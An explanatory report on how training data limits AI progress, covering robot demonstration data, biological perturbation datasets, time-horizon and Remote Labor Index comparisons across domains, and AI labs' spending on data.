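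General-purpose models could further reduce the need for robot data. In Anthropic's own tests, Claude Fable 5.2, a model mainly for programming and reasoning, scored 64.9% on a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed tasks, up from 27.6% for its predecessor. Anthropic says this beats most models built specifically for robots. But general models can be too slow to control robots directly. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 74.8% on a different simulated benchmark but took an average of 18.56 seconds to choose each action.

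### Touch, unfamiliar bodies and rare events

Training robots on more human video helps with some movements much more than others. Yuan and colleagues kept about 350 hours of robot data fixed and increased the human video from 1% to 100% of their 1,850 hours. The error in predicting the position of a real robot's wrists fell by about a fifth, but the errors in wrist rotation and finger position did not fall consistently. The researchers suspect that hand tracking is too inaccurate for fine movements and that human and robot hands differ too much. In simulated trials, the success rate rose by only five or six percentage points, to around 45%.

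This seems to conflict with *EgoScale*, where finger movements were important to the robot's success. Zheng and colleagues had over ten times as much video and used a robot hand that closely resembles a human one. The survey *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026) emphasises the similar hand and the matched data when assessing their result. Zheng and colleagues also got large gains on a robot with three-fingered hands, after adding some data from that robot. Using human video for a very different machine will probably still require more robot data than they collected.

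Data from other robots can also help. Lin, Arora and colleagues, in *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training*, added 1,150 hours from 12 other robot set-ups to 523 hours from their own. This improved performance on new tasks and in scenes with a changed appearance, but made no significant difference on familiar tasks. Google DeepMind (2026) says its latest model for use on robots can adapt to a completely new body with a few hours of data. Some earlier data therefore remains useful when a robot's design changes.

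Missing touch data is harder to make up for with more of the same video. O'Shei notes that pictures of hands don't contain a robot's joint forces, touch readings or motor limits. Tracking the hands, as NVIDIA did for Human-1M, shows where they went but not how hard they pressed. Memories.ai's customers now ask for wrist cameras, which show the moment of contact more clearly. A camera still can't distinguish a safe grip on an egg from one that is too tight until the shell breaks, so learning the right force probably requires sensors on the person's hands or practice by the robot.

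Total hours overstate how much useful data has been collected when the recordings are repetitive. Li Zhongyu, a robotics researcher at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told 易 that playing one video 100,000 times might add up to 100,000 hours but would add hardly any useful information. Recording a seamstress who repeats the same seam all day has a similar problem. When Yuan and colleagues replaced a mixture of data sources with a single source of about the same size, the error in wrist position became 2.8 to 5.7 times as large. The change also affected the robot part of the training, so reduced variety may not explain all of the difference. Generalist also considers quality and diversity more important than volume, though prediction errors differed by less than 5% among the eight datasets it compared.

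Rare events are the hardest to cover. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, or about 300 boxes an hour, so with a 99% success rate, a robot working continuously would fail about three times an hour. An hour of demonstrations at that speed has only a 3% chance of including a problem that occurs once in 10,000 boxes. Generalist shows GEN-1 packing blocks 1,800 times in a row. If those were typical, independent attempts, they would suggest a failure rate below about one in 600, but a company naturally publishes its best runs.

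Robots in use would meet rare problems more often than people making demonstrations would, which is a strong reason to collect data from those robots. Better control can also prevent some failures without more recordings. When NVIDIA added a reasoning model that checked GR00T 2's work and dealt with dropped parts, the success rate for toy assembly rose from 71–84% to 97–98%. 易 points out that neither GR00T 2 nor Fable 5.2 has yet proved reliable over long periods in complex factories, where there may be no one to reset the table after each mistake.

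## How fast can biological data be produced?

Like robot data, most biological data has to come from physical work, and some kinds take far longer to produce than others. Laboratories read DNA cheaply and in vast amounts, but determining the shapes of molecules is slow and expensive. The scarcest data shows how cells, animals and people respond when researchers change something about them, and a model needs such data to predict what a treatment will do. Since 2025, companies and research institutes have measured these responses in hundreds of millions of cells grown in dishes. Data from animals and patients accumulates more slowly because researchers have to wait months or years for the effects to appear.

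### Sequences and structures

A sequence is the order of the chemical units in a piece of DNA or a protein. The Human Genome Project took 13 years and about $3 billion to produce the first human DNA sequence. A laboratory can now read a person's genome in about a day for a few hundred dollars. Genes encode proteins, so cheap DNA sequencing has also revealed hundreds of millions of protein sequences.

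A protein's structure is the arrangement of its atoms in space, which largely determines what the protein can do. Scientists most often find it by purifying the protein, crystallizing it, and calculating the atoms' positions from how the crystals scatter X-rays, but some proteins never form usable crystals. Since 1971, scientists have placed their results in the Protein Data Bank, a free public archive. According to Kourabi and Patel, the archive held 170,000 structures when Google DeepMind used it to train AlphaFold, a model that predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. The American team that helps run the archive estimates that a structure costs about $100,000 on average to produce, so replacing those 170,000 would cost roughly $17 billion.

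DeepMind didn't have to pay for the protein structures AlphaFold started with, because public funders had already paid for most of them over nearly five decades, for reasons unrelated to AI. The Protein Data Bank now holds more than 240,000 structures and gains about 15,000 a year. Even at today's pace, scientists would need 11 years to produce as many as AlphaFold started with.

AlphaFold also benefited from uniform data. Every entry has the same format, and two laboratories that study the same protein usually get nearly the same structure. Data on how cells respond to a drug is much less uniform, because the result depends on the type of cell, the dose, the timing and often the laboratory. AlphaFold could also learn from protein sequences, which are far more plentiful than structures, because two positions that tend to change together from one species to another are often close together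 in the folded protein.

### Do larger protein and genome models keep improving?

For some purposes, making protein models larger has stopped helping. Meta trained its ESM-2 models on protein sequences. The version with 15 billion parameters does slightly worse than the one with 650 million on ProteinGym, a benchmark that compares predictions with laboratory measurements of mutations' effects. A likely reason is that a larger model gets better at predicting which sequences occur in nature, which is only loosely related to how much damage a mutation does.

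Genome models have recently improved by learning from new kinds of measurement. Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues at Google DeepMind describe one such model in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*. It reads a million letters of DNA and a description of a tissue or cell type, then predicts how active the genes are there. It learned partly from single-cell atlases, which record gene activity in individual cells throughout the human and mouse body. More DNA sequences alone would not have shown which genes are active in, for example, a kidney cell. With nine in ten of its selections correct, the model found twice as many of the DNA variants that change a gene's activity in particular cells as earlier models did. The model's design also changed, so the new data may not explain the whole gain.

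Some gaps in the data are deliberate. The Arc Institute, a nonprofit research organisation, trained its genome model Evo 2 without the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants, to make the model less useful for designing pathogens.

### How a large perturbation experiment works

A perturbation is a deliberate change to a cell, such as turning down a gene or adding a drug. Researchers usually measure its effect through RNA. Cells copy their active genes into RNA, so the amount of RNA from each gene shows roughly how active that gene is.

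Researchers often turn genes down with CRISPR interference, or CRISPRi. A virus carries a guide into each cell, and the guide directs a blocking protein to one gene. Researchers can mix thousands of guides in one dish, so that neighbouring cells have different genes turned down. Some guides match no gene, and the cells that receive them serve as controls. A few days later, the researchers read each cell's RNA along with its guide, which identifies the gene they turned down.

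Drugs are harder to mix, because every cell in a dish would receive all of them. *Tahoe-100M*, a 2025 dataset of 100 million cells, was made by mixing the cells instead. Parse Biosciences' *Unleashing the Power of AI-driven Drug Discovery* describes how researchers grew 50 cancer cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory) together and treated them for 24 hours with 379 drugs at three concentrations. Small genetic differences, visible in the RNA, show which line each cell came from.

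The researchers then separated the cells, fixed them with chemicals to stop them changing, and labelled them in batches of more than 10 million. To label the cells, a laboratory spreads them across a plate of small wells, adds a different chemical tag to each well, mixes all the cells and repeats the process. With 96 wells, three rounds give about 885,000 combinations of tags and four rounds give 85 million, so cells rarely share a combination. A sequencing machine can then read the RNA from all the cells at once, and software uses the tags to match the RNA to the cell it came from.

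Most methods of this kind destroy the cell (*SCALE*, 2026), so researchers using them can't measure the same cell before and after treatment and have to compare a group of treated cells with a group of untreated ones. They need many cells in each group because the RNA counts from a single cell contain many zeros and technical noise.

The last step is to correct for batch effects, which are differences caused by how and when a laboratory handled the cells. Suppose technicians process one drug's cells on Monday and another's on Tuesday, with a fresh bottle of reagent. A model trained on the results could learn the effect of the new bottle as part of the second drug's effect. Laboratories reduce this risk by comparing treated cells with untreated cells from the same plate and by repeating plates. In *Tahoe-100M*, all 50 cell lines also shared a dish, which removed handling differences between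 them. Xaira Therapeutics, a drug company, fixes and freezes its cells so it can store those from different days and process them together. Xaira says in a press release carried by Webull that a shortage of large, high-quality perturbation datasets has held back models of cells.

### How large the datasets are

The table compares four large datasets. A condition is one perturbation in one type of cell or, in Tahoe's next dataset, one drug tested on cells that represent one patient.

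| Dataset | Status | Cells | Conditions | Cells per condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tahoe-100M | Released in 2025 | 100 million | 56,829 | 1,760 |
| Xaira's X-Atlas/Orion | Released in 2025 | 8 million | About 40,000 | 200 |
| Tahoe's next dataset | Planned | Over 120 million | 225,000 | 530 |
| Illumina's Billion Cell Atlas | 150 million cells sequenced | 1 billion | 10 million | 100 |

The number of conditions in Tahoe-100M comes from Parse Biosciences' *Scaling Single Cell Discovery to 100 Million Cells*. Tahoe Therapeutics is making its next dataset with the Arc Institute and Biohub, a nonprofit biomedical research organisation. By Arc Institute's figures, it will have about a fifth more cells than Tahoe-100M but roughly four times as many conditions. The partners are therefore putting most of their extra effort into covering more conditions.

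Illumina, which makes sequencing machines, has the largest detailed plan. Illumina (2026) announced in January that its Billion Cell Atlas would be the first part of a five-billion-cell atlas, to be finished within three years. The first billion cells will cover 20,000 genes, each turned up and turned down, in 250 types of human cell. Illumina has counted 150 million cells so far, 3% of the five billion. If the plan succeeds, the largest dataset will have grown 50-fold in about four years, or 2.7-fold a year, which matches Epoch AI's estimate of growth in language models' training sets.

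Other projects cover different organisms and settings. In February 2025 the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), a philanthropic organisation, launched the Billion Cells Project, which began with mice, zebrafish and human cells. PerturbAI (2026) released data on eight million brain cells whose genes it had altered in living tissue. On 3 December 2026, MegaRobo (2026), a Chinese laboratory-automation company, announced a "trillion-scale" atlas, a long-term project that has only just started.

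These projects' announcements don't give a cost per cell. Contrary Research, the research arm of a venture capital firm, reports that newer chemistry has more than halved the cost of analysing a cell, to below one cent in some settings. At one cent per cell, Tahoe-100M would have cost $1 million, and Illumina's five-billion-cell atlas would cost $50 million. The real totals are probably higher, because such prices tend to exclude growing the cells and much of the sequencing. Even at ten times the price, Illumina's atlas would cost far less than the structures used to train AlphaFold.

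The number of possible experiments is a much bigger obstacle than the price of measuring one cell. Humans have about 20,000 protein-coding genes, which make 200 million pairs. Testing the effect of changing every pair in 250 types of cell, with 100 cells per condition, would take five trillion cells and cost $50 billion at one cent each. Those tests would cover only one moment after each change and would not include drugs. Laboratories can therefore measure only a small fraction of the combinations, and models will have to predict the rest.

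### Has more perturbation data helped?

Early tests of such predictions were discouraging. In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple methods. Five of the models were foundation models, first trained on data from large collections of cells. None of the seven did better than the simple methods, one of which predicted the effect of changing two genes by adding the effects of changing each one alone.

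Other researchers reached similar conclusions. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) found that a simple method beat the best deep-learning models. *Systema* compared three established models with simple averages on ten datasets and found that the averages did about as well as the models. Averages do well because many perturbations have similar effects, such as slowing a cell's growth. A model can therefore get a respectable score by learning this shared response, without learning what any particular gene does. The problem has persisted with newer methods. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported the result stated in its title on four datasets.

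Defenders of the larger models reply that the outcome depends on what the tests measure. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that foundation models do better on some measures in several recent benchmarks, and describes the question as open.

The Virtual Cell Challenge, an annual competition run by the Arc Institute, gives a more direct comparison because the organisers keep the correct answers secret. In 2025, teams were shown how turning down some genes affected human embryonic stem cells, and had to predict the effects of turning down others. The institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that the models did not consistently beat simple baselines on every measure. Almost all did worse than the baseline at predicting the exact activity of each gene, although they had improved at identifying which genes would change. The winning entries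 combined deep learning with ordinary statistics. Turbine, a company that entered, argues that with relevant data, models can predict some effects almost as closely as repeated laboratory experiments agree with each other.

The 2026 competition was harder. Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026) says that teams received only data on undisturbed cells from each test line and a list of genes, and had to predict what turning down each gene would do. They could train on any other data they had. DeepTech's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that public data from one other cell line already covered 277 of the 300 genes, and data from two more covered 298. The task was therefore mainly to predict how a known response would differ in an unfamiliar cell.

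The results suggest that more varied data helps, but they don't prove it. Illumina won with a score of 0.440, while the next six teams scored between 0.315 and 0.335. Illumina (2026) credits its atlas, which covers more than 200 disease-related cell lines, according to DeepTech. But Illumina also used its own statistical method to decide which earlier experiments to trust. Without a run of the same method on less data, outsiders can't tell how much the atlas contributed.

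The runner-up, FlowState, consisted of two independent researchers with no laboratory. They assembled 222 public datasets from 128 studies, covering 86 cellular settings, and spent much of their effort making the data comparable, since even gene names differed between studies. They finished just ahead of Xaira, whose foundation model had trained on more than 37 million cells, many of them from its own experiments. The gap was less than 0.01, so the two teams' ranking means little, but the near tie shows that careful work on varied public data can compete with a large private collection.

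The leading models all predicted responses that were too alike from one type of cell to another, a weakness that more of the same data might not fix. When the organisers examined the top ten entries on an earlier set of cell lines, the similarity between cell types was 0.77 to 0.89 in the predictions, compared with 0.55 in the real experiments. The models also predicted too many changes. Turning down a gene typically changed the activity of 22 to 44 others, but Illumina's model predicted about 500. Scores were lowest on a brain-tumour line in which real responses were unusually large. David Burke, an adviser to the Arc Institute, said the models so far add little to what researchers could learn by looking up the same experiment in another cell line.

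Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained CellGemma, a language model released on 1 December 2026, on 564 million cell profiles and then on 15,905 perturbations across 235 cell lines (*Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma*, 2026). They subtracted the average response from each example, so that the model had to learn what was particular to each gene, drug and cell. Repeated experiments never agree perfectly, so they scored each model against the best result that the noise in the data allows. CellGemma captured 49% of this achievable signal, compared with 33% for the simple average and 31% for the best earlier model with similarly broad coverage.

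CellGemma shows that a large model with enough data can beat the average, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from having more data, because Wang and colleagues also changed the training method. To test whether the predictions were useful, they had the model search 15,000 compounds for ones that would make thyroid cancer cells display more of a protein that engineered immune cells can attack. In the laboratory, some of its suggestions worked and helped the immune cells kill the cancer cells, although the effect varied between cell lines. A model that is wrong half the time can still save researchers a lot of work if it narrows thousands of candidates to a few dozen worth testing.

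### Which delays can money and robots cut?

The easiest way to get more data with more money is to run more experiments at the same time. A 24-hour drug treatment takes 24 hours whether a laboratory tests one drug or a thousand, and the laboratory can process millions of cells together by pooling and labelling them.

Experiments that must run one after another are harder to speed up than experiments that can run in parallel. Suppose a round of experiments takes three days to grow the cells, one day to treat them, and four days for handling, sequencing and analysis. Robots that cut the last stage to one day would shorten the round from eight days to five, so the laboratory could complete 1.6 times as many rounds a year. Ten such laboratories would produce ten times as much data, but none would finish a round sooner. The wait for results matters most for RL, because the model can't learn from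 an experiment until the result arrives.

Several companies are building robotic laboratories to produce data for AI. Kourabi and Patel describe Medra, which plans to use hundreds of robots to produce biological data for AI labs, and Periodic Labs, which is building a laboratory whose results will train an AI scientist. OpenAI has let GPT-5 propose changes to a laboratory procedure and revise them based on the results, without human help. Robots can work overnight and handle every sample the same way, which should reduce batch effects. But engineers have worked on laboratory automation for decades, and Kourabi and Patel expect progress to come from focusing on a narrow range of experiments, not from a sudden breakthrough.

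Even an automated experiment costs far more than running a coding test. Kourabi and Patel estimate that a single biological experiment costs hundreds to thousands of dollars. A lab training a model might make 64 attempts at one coding task, and 64 experiments at $500 each would cost $32,000. Training on real experiments therefore requires methods that learn from far fewer attempts.

The largest public commitment will fund less new data than its total suggests. Biohub's *Open data for predictive AI models of biology* (2026) announced $1.8 billion in October for open biological data. More than $500 million of this is the value of data that the US National Institutes of Health had already funded and will now help to standardise. Another $400 million will go to better measurement technology, such as microscopes that can image millions of cells in living tissue. Better instruments could speed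 up data production later, but they will add few measurements at first. The US Department of Energy will contribute more than $500 million over five years, partly through automated laboratories.

Cell biology limits how quickly experiments can produce data. Many human cell lines take about a day to divide, and turning stem cells into beating heart muscle, which Illumina includes in its atlas, takes weeks. Other cells barely grow outside the body. According to the Arc Institute, it is difficult or impossible to directly perturb rare cell types, diseased cells that change when cultured, and tissues that depend on their surroundings. PerturbAI altered genes in living brains rather than in cultured cells, which gives a more realistic picture but requires raising and caring for animals.

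Data from whole animals and people take the longest to produce. A standard test of whether a drug causes cancer in rats lasts two years, so a research group could run at most five in succession in a decade, however large its budget. A trial that measures five-year survival takes at least five years. Enrolling more patients can reveal common effects sooner, but not a side effect that first appears in the fifth year. These data are also the most relevant to treatment. Wang and colleagues note that over 90% of drug candidates that reach clinical trials fail, often because the mechanism they target doesn't change the disease in different groups of patients.

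Old records can save some of this time. UK Biobank, a British research project, recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has followed their health ever since, so a model can immediately learn from more than 15 years of outcomes. But such records contain little information about drugs that nobody took during those years. Researchers also need patients' consent and the approval of ethics committees, and people who agreed to one medical study may not have agreed to let a company train AI on their data. Asking them again takes time, and some will have died or will refuse.

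## Has AI improved more slowly where data is scarce?

AI is worse at work for which it has little training data, but most measurements don't show it improving more slowly there. In 2025, models' ability to operate software by mouse and keyboard was about two years behind their programming ability, but was improving at a similar rate. AI agents' success rate on freelance projects has since risen from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year. Progress may be slower on work that takes judgement. These comparisons are a weak test of whether the amount of data determines how fast AI improves, because work in fields with plenty of data also tends to be easy to check, profitable and well measured.

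### Task lengths across domains

A shortage of data could delay AI progress in a field or slow it down permanently. If AI starts two years late in a field but then improves as fast as it has in programming, it will reach its current programming level there in two years, but at a fifth of that speed it will take far longer. AI's current ability in a field doesn't show which is happening, so forecasters have to compare rates of improvement.

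METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) makes the broadest comparison. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, at which the model succeeds half the time. METR estimated horizons from existing benchmarks and public scores:

| Kind of work | Time horizon in early 2025 | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Programming and research tasks | About 100 minutes | About 4 months |
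| Contest mathematics | Roughly 50 to 200 minutes | About 3 months |
| Using websites and desktop programs | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Not directly comparable | About 20 months |

At one doubling every four months, a 50-fold gap takes about 23 months to close, which is why METR puts computer use two years behind. The web has few recordings of people clicking through software, and this scarcity seems to have delayed progress rather than slowed its rate. But the paper on OSWorld, one of the two benchmarks, traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks. Better tools for clicking might have fixed many of those without new data.

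Driving doesn't fit the claim that the amount of available data determines how fast AI improves. Tesla can record driving from its customers' cars, so it has far more data than most robot makers, yet it had the slowest progress in the comparison. METR measured driving differently, by how long a car goes between failures, and a car has to be much more reliable than a programming assistant. Slow progress can therefore have causes other than a shortage of data.

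### Faster progress in code, and doubts about judgement

Progress in programming has sped up since METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's January 2026 update, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year. METR (2026) attributed part of the change to new test tasks, which made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%. *WeirdML Time Horizons* found a doubling time of 4.8 months on a separate set of machine-learning problems, with horizons growing from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. A language model estimated how long people would take on these problems, so the hours are less certain than the trend.

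The timing suggests that RL caused much of the acceleration. Epoch AI found that several measures of ability began rising faster around the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024. Its evidence comes mostly from programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the faster pace to labs scaling up RL, and expects progress to slow once RL takes up a sizable share of their computing budgets. If that is right, the acceleration came partly from moving compute to RL, not only from new tasks and graders.

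Doubling times are more reliable than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's results to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This is a reason to compare domains by doubling time, but equal doubling times don't necessarily mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that software tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore takes much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Computer-use horizons were about two minutes in early 2025, so if the same pattern holds there,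 the next few doublings would have required little real improvement.

METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when METR judges the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) therefore added tasks that require judgement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas those of a year ago were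 clearly below it, though two ratings are too few to estimate a rate of improvement.

The philosophy result counts against the simplest version of the data explanation, because people have published an enormous amount of philosophical argument. Far fewer of those arguments come with the reliable grades that RL requires.

AI companies' records of their own research show a similar gap within a single field. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how well its agents did its researchers' work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs and 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference software, which runs finished models. All of this is digital work at a company with strong reason to automate it, so the total amount of code in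 a field is a poor guide to performance on a particular task.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses the OpenAI data to argue that AI is also improving more slowly at real work. Naam compared models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they complete 80% of the time. Horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured internally for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than expected from benchmark trends.

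Naam's comparison is the best evidence so far that AI's rate of improvement differs as well as its level of performance, but it covers only four months at one company. He also discusses the objection that impossible tasks could distort the comparison. If one task in ten were impossible, a model would need to succeed at 89% of the rest to reach 80% overall.

### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on paid work from many fields, most of which have less suitable training data than programming. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI, a data company, collected 240 real freelance projects from 358 freelancers. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* lists 23 fields, including architecture, video animation, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals more than 6,000 hours and cost over $140,000, an average of about 25 hours and $600 each.

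An agent receives the client's instructions and files and must deliver the finished work. According to The Decoder, human evaluators compare the result with what the paid professional delivered. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they judge the agent's work at least as good. An architectural model with one wall in the wrong place might therefore count as a complete failure.

When Ren, Hausenloy and colleagues (2025) introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%. The summer 2026 scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and the latest from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026):

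| Date | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects completed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| First half of 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

This is nearly as fast as recent progress on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark. Odds, meaning successes divided by failures, give a fairer comparison than percentages, because a rise from 2% to 4% is a different achievement from a rise from 50% to 52%. The best agent's odds on the index rose 27-fold in just over a year, doubling about every 2.6 months. On SWE-Bench Pro, the odds doubled about every 2.1 months over the eight months of rapid progress that OpenAI reported. The comparison is rough, since SWE-Bench Pro has many faulty graders, and odds rise faster on a benchmark whose tasks are all about equally hard.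 But it does not suggest that AI is improving several times more slowly at freelance work in general than at coding.

Success on freelance projects doesn't mean that agents can replace employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Freelance projects are self-contained, whereas office work often depends on things that colleagues know but nobody has written down.

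### Why did the freelance scores rise?

New data is a plausible explanation, because labs were buying far more expert demonstrations and workplace tasks during the same months. Transfer from programming could also have helped, since an agent that programs better can write scripts to analyse data, build a game or generate a three-dimensional model. Or the models may have become better at planning, checking their work and correcting mistakes, which would help in every field.

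A fairly small improvement in reliability could have produced most of the rise. Suppose a 25-hour project has 25 parts, and one bad part ruins it. Raising an agent's success rate on each part from 86.3% to 96.5% raises the share of projects it completes from 2.5% to 41%. That is a 16-fold increase, even though the error rate only falls to about a quarter of its earlier level. Depue uses the same reasoning to argue that data becomes more valuable as a job nears full automation, because a dataset that fixes the last 1% of errors can decide whether AI does the whole job. The same argument applies to any other improvement that removes errors.

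Comparing models from the same company gives some evidence that general ability matters. In July, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 15.8% and its Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% in the same round of tests. In November, Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% and Opus 5.5 scored about 21%. Anthropic doesn't publish its training sets, but its models probably share most of their purchased data. If they do, something else, such as model size or a longer RL run, accounts for the roughly twofold difference each time.

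Some of the rise may have come from the harness around the models, which the Center for AI Safety improved before the July tests. Running an older model with the new harness would show how much the improvement contributed.

Scores for each of the 23 fields would help distinguish between the other explanations. If purchased data caused the rise, the largest gains should come in the fields where labs bought the most data, soon after they bought it. If transfer from programming caused it, fields where code can do much of the work, such as data analysis, should improve before hand-drawn animation. If general ability caused it, scores should rise in all 23 fields at about the same time, including those too small for any lab to buy data for. Labs keep their purchases secret, so outsiders can apply only part of this test.

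### Comparing companies in the same field

Depue wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI was pulling ahead in mathematics and Anthropic in cybersecurity, and he attributed both leads to targeted data collection. He credited carefully chosen text, custom RL tasks and environments with much of the visible progress over the previous year.

This comparison avoids several weaknesses of comparing one field with another. Both companies can check proofs equally easily and download the same public papers, so the nature of mathematics can't explain why one is ahead. But Depue also mentions "dedicated research teams", and a company that makes mathematics a priority will give it more researchers and compute as well as more data. He gives no measurements that would separate the effect of the data from the effects of the researchers and compute.

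A lead based on data may also be short-lived. In November, Anthropic reported that its new models had taken 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it so that a computer can check every step. Anthropic may have collected more mathematical data, or a better general model may have needed less of it.

Depue also claims that models would be as good at accounting, legal advice and many medical tasks as they are at software engineering if they had the same coverage in pre-training and RL. He expects physical work to follow about three years behind. He reports no experiment that tests the claim about coverage. The claim also leaves out much of the difficulty, because equal RL coverage would require graders as dependable as a programmer's tests. A lab could buy every contract a law firm has written and still be unable to tell automatically which of two new contracts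 would protect the client better.

### What usually comes with plentiful data

Ease of checking is the hardest factor to separate from data, partly because it lets labs produce data. A lab with a reliable grader can generate as many scored attempts as its compute allows. Two explanations for progress in programming, that it had data and that programs are easy to test, are therefore partly the same. The difference matters when a lab decides what to do about a weak field. Buying records of the work helps if the model has never seen it, but helps much less if the lab can't tell good work from bad.

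Commercial demand also affects how quickly AI improves in a field. Labs expected programming tools to sell, so they devoted data, computing power and researchers' attention to programming all at once. Computer-based work is also easier to practise, because a model can attempt thousands of spreadsheet tasks at the same time, while every attempt at folding a shirt occupies a robot. If AI improves slowly at a neglected physical trade, a lack of data is only one of several possible reasons.

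Benchmarks bias the comparison further. METR points out that most benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which also makes it easy to improve scores through RL, and that their creators may choose fields where they expect progress soon. Its benchmarks mostly leave out the skills used in management and nursing, which it names as the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Fields with little data often have no scores over time, so the slowest progress may go unmeasured. Even the Remote Labor Index includes only work that a freelancer can deliver as a file.

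The scores are evidence against the idea that AI stays weak in fields where the public web has little useful training data. They can't show how much faster a field would improve with twice as much data, because nobody outside the labs knows how much data the labs used for each field.

### Adding data and measuring the gain

Experiments that add data to one model avoid most of these problems. Chen and colleagues' coding tasks and NVIDIA's human video both produced clear gains, so domain data does improve performance in coding and robotics.

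But the size of the gain depends on what other improvements the developers could have made. Yang and colleagues' program-rebuilding environments, for example, added almost nothing once the model followed a better working procedure. An experiment that adds data to a weak set-up can make data look more important than it is.

A direct test of Depue's claim would train one copy of a model on as many accounting tasks as labs use for coding, and train another copy by the same amount on other work. Matching the number of GitHub tasks that DeepSeek used for V3.2 would cost about $25 million at $1,000 a task, which a leading lab could easily afford. If the first copy improved at accounting far more than the second, a lack of accounting data would have been limiting the model. If both improved about equally, the gain would have come from transfer or from the extra training. If neither improved much,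 the lab would still have to find out whether the tasks were poor, the graders were unreliable or the model lacked accounting examples comparable to the decades of public work that programmers have left online.

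## How much can money speed up data production?

More money speeds up data production, but doubling the budget usually produces less than twice as much useful data. The leading AI companies could afford to spend several times what they spend now, but they have difficulty finding enough people who can check the data. Larger budgets also raise experts' pay and attract dishonest suppliers.

### What labs spend now

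Mercor's accounts show how fast the market is growing. The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reported that the company took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. About 91% came from AI model developers. The $614 million is gross revenue, which includes what Mercor passes on to its contractors. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026) puts the contractors' share at about two-thirds, which would be roughly $410 million over the six months.

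Depue's estimate of $7 billion a year for all data vendors looks plausible beside these figures. By summer Mercor was earning at a rate of $2 billion a year, double its rate four months earlier, according to Outlook Business' *AI Training Startup Mercor Aims to Double Valuation to $20 Bn*. Its competitor Surge AI earned about $1.2 billion in 2024, and Kourabi and Patel count more than 35 companies that sell RL environments. The $7 billion excludes the data work that labs do themselves, which may be substantial. A founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently moved much more data work in-house, and Huxiu repeats a report that nine in ten researchers at DeepSeek work on data.

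Labs spend far more on compute than on data. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Nolan, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, 2026). It spent $9.9 billion, or 58% of revenue, on compute and infrastructure (钛媒体, *Anthropic第三季度算力及基础设施支出达99亿美元*, 2026). At that rate, it spends $7 billion every nine weeks.

Nolan's account of Anthropic's stock-market filing has no separate figure for data, but the totals put an upper limit on data spending. Operating expenses were $17.5 billion. Subtracting compute and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations leaves about $5.6 billion for staff, marketing, data and everything else.

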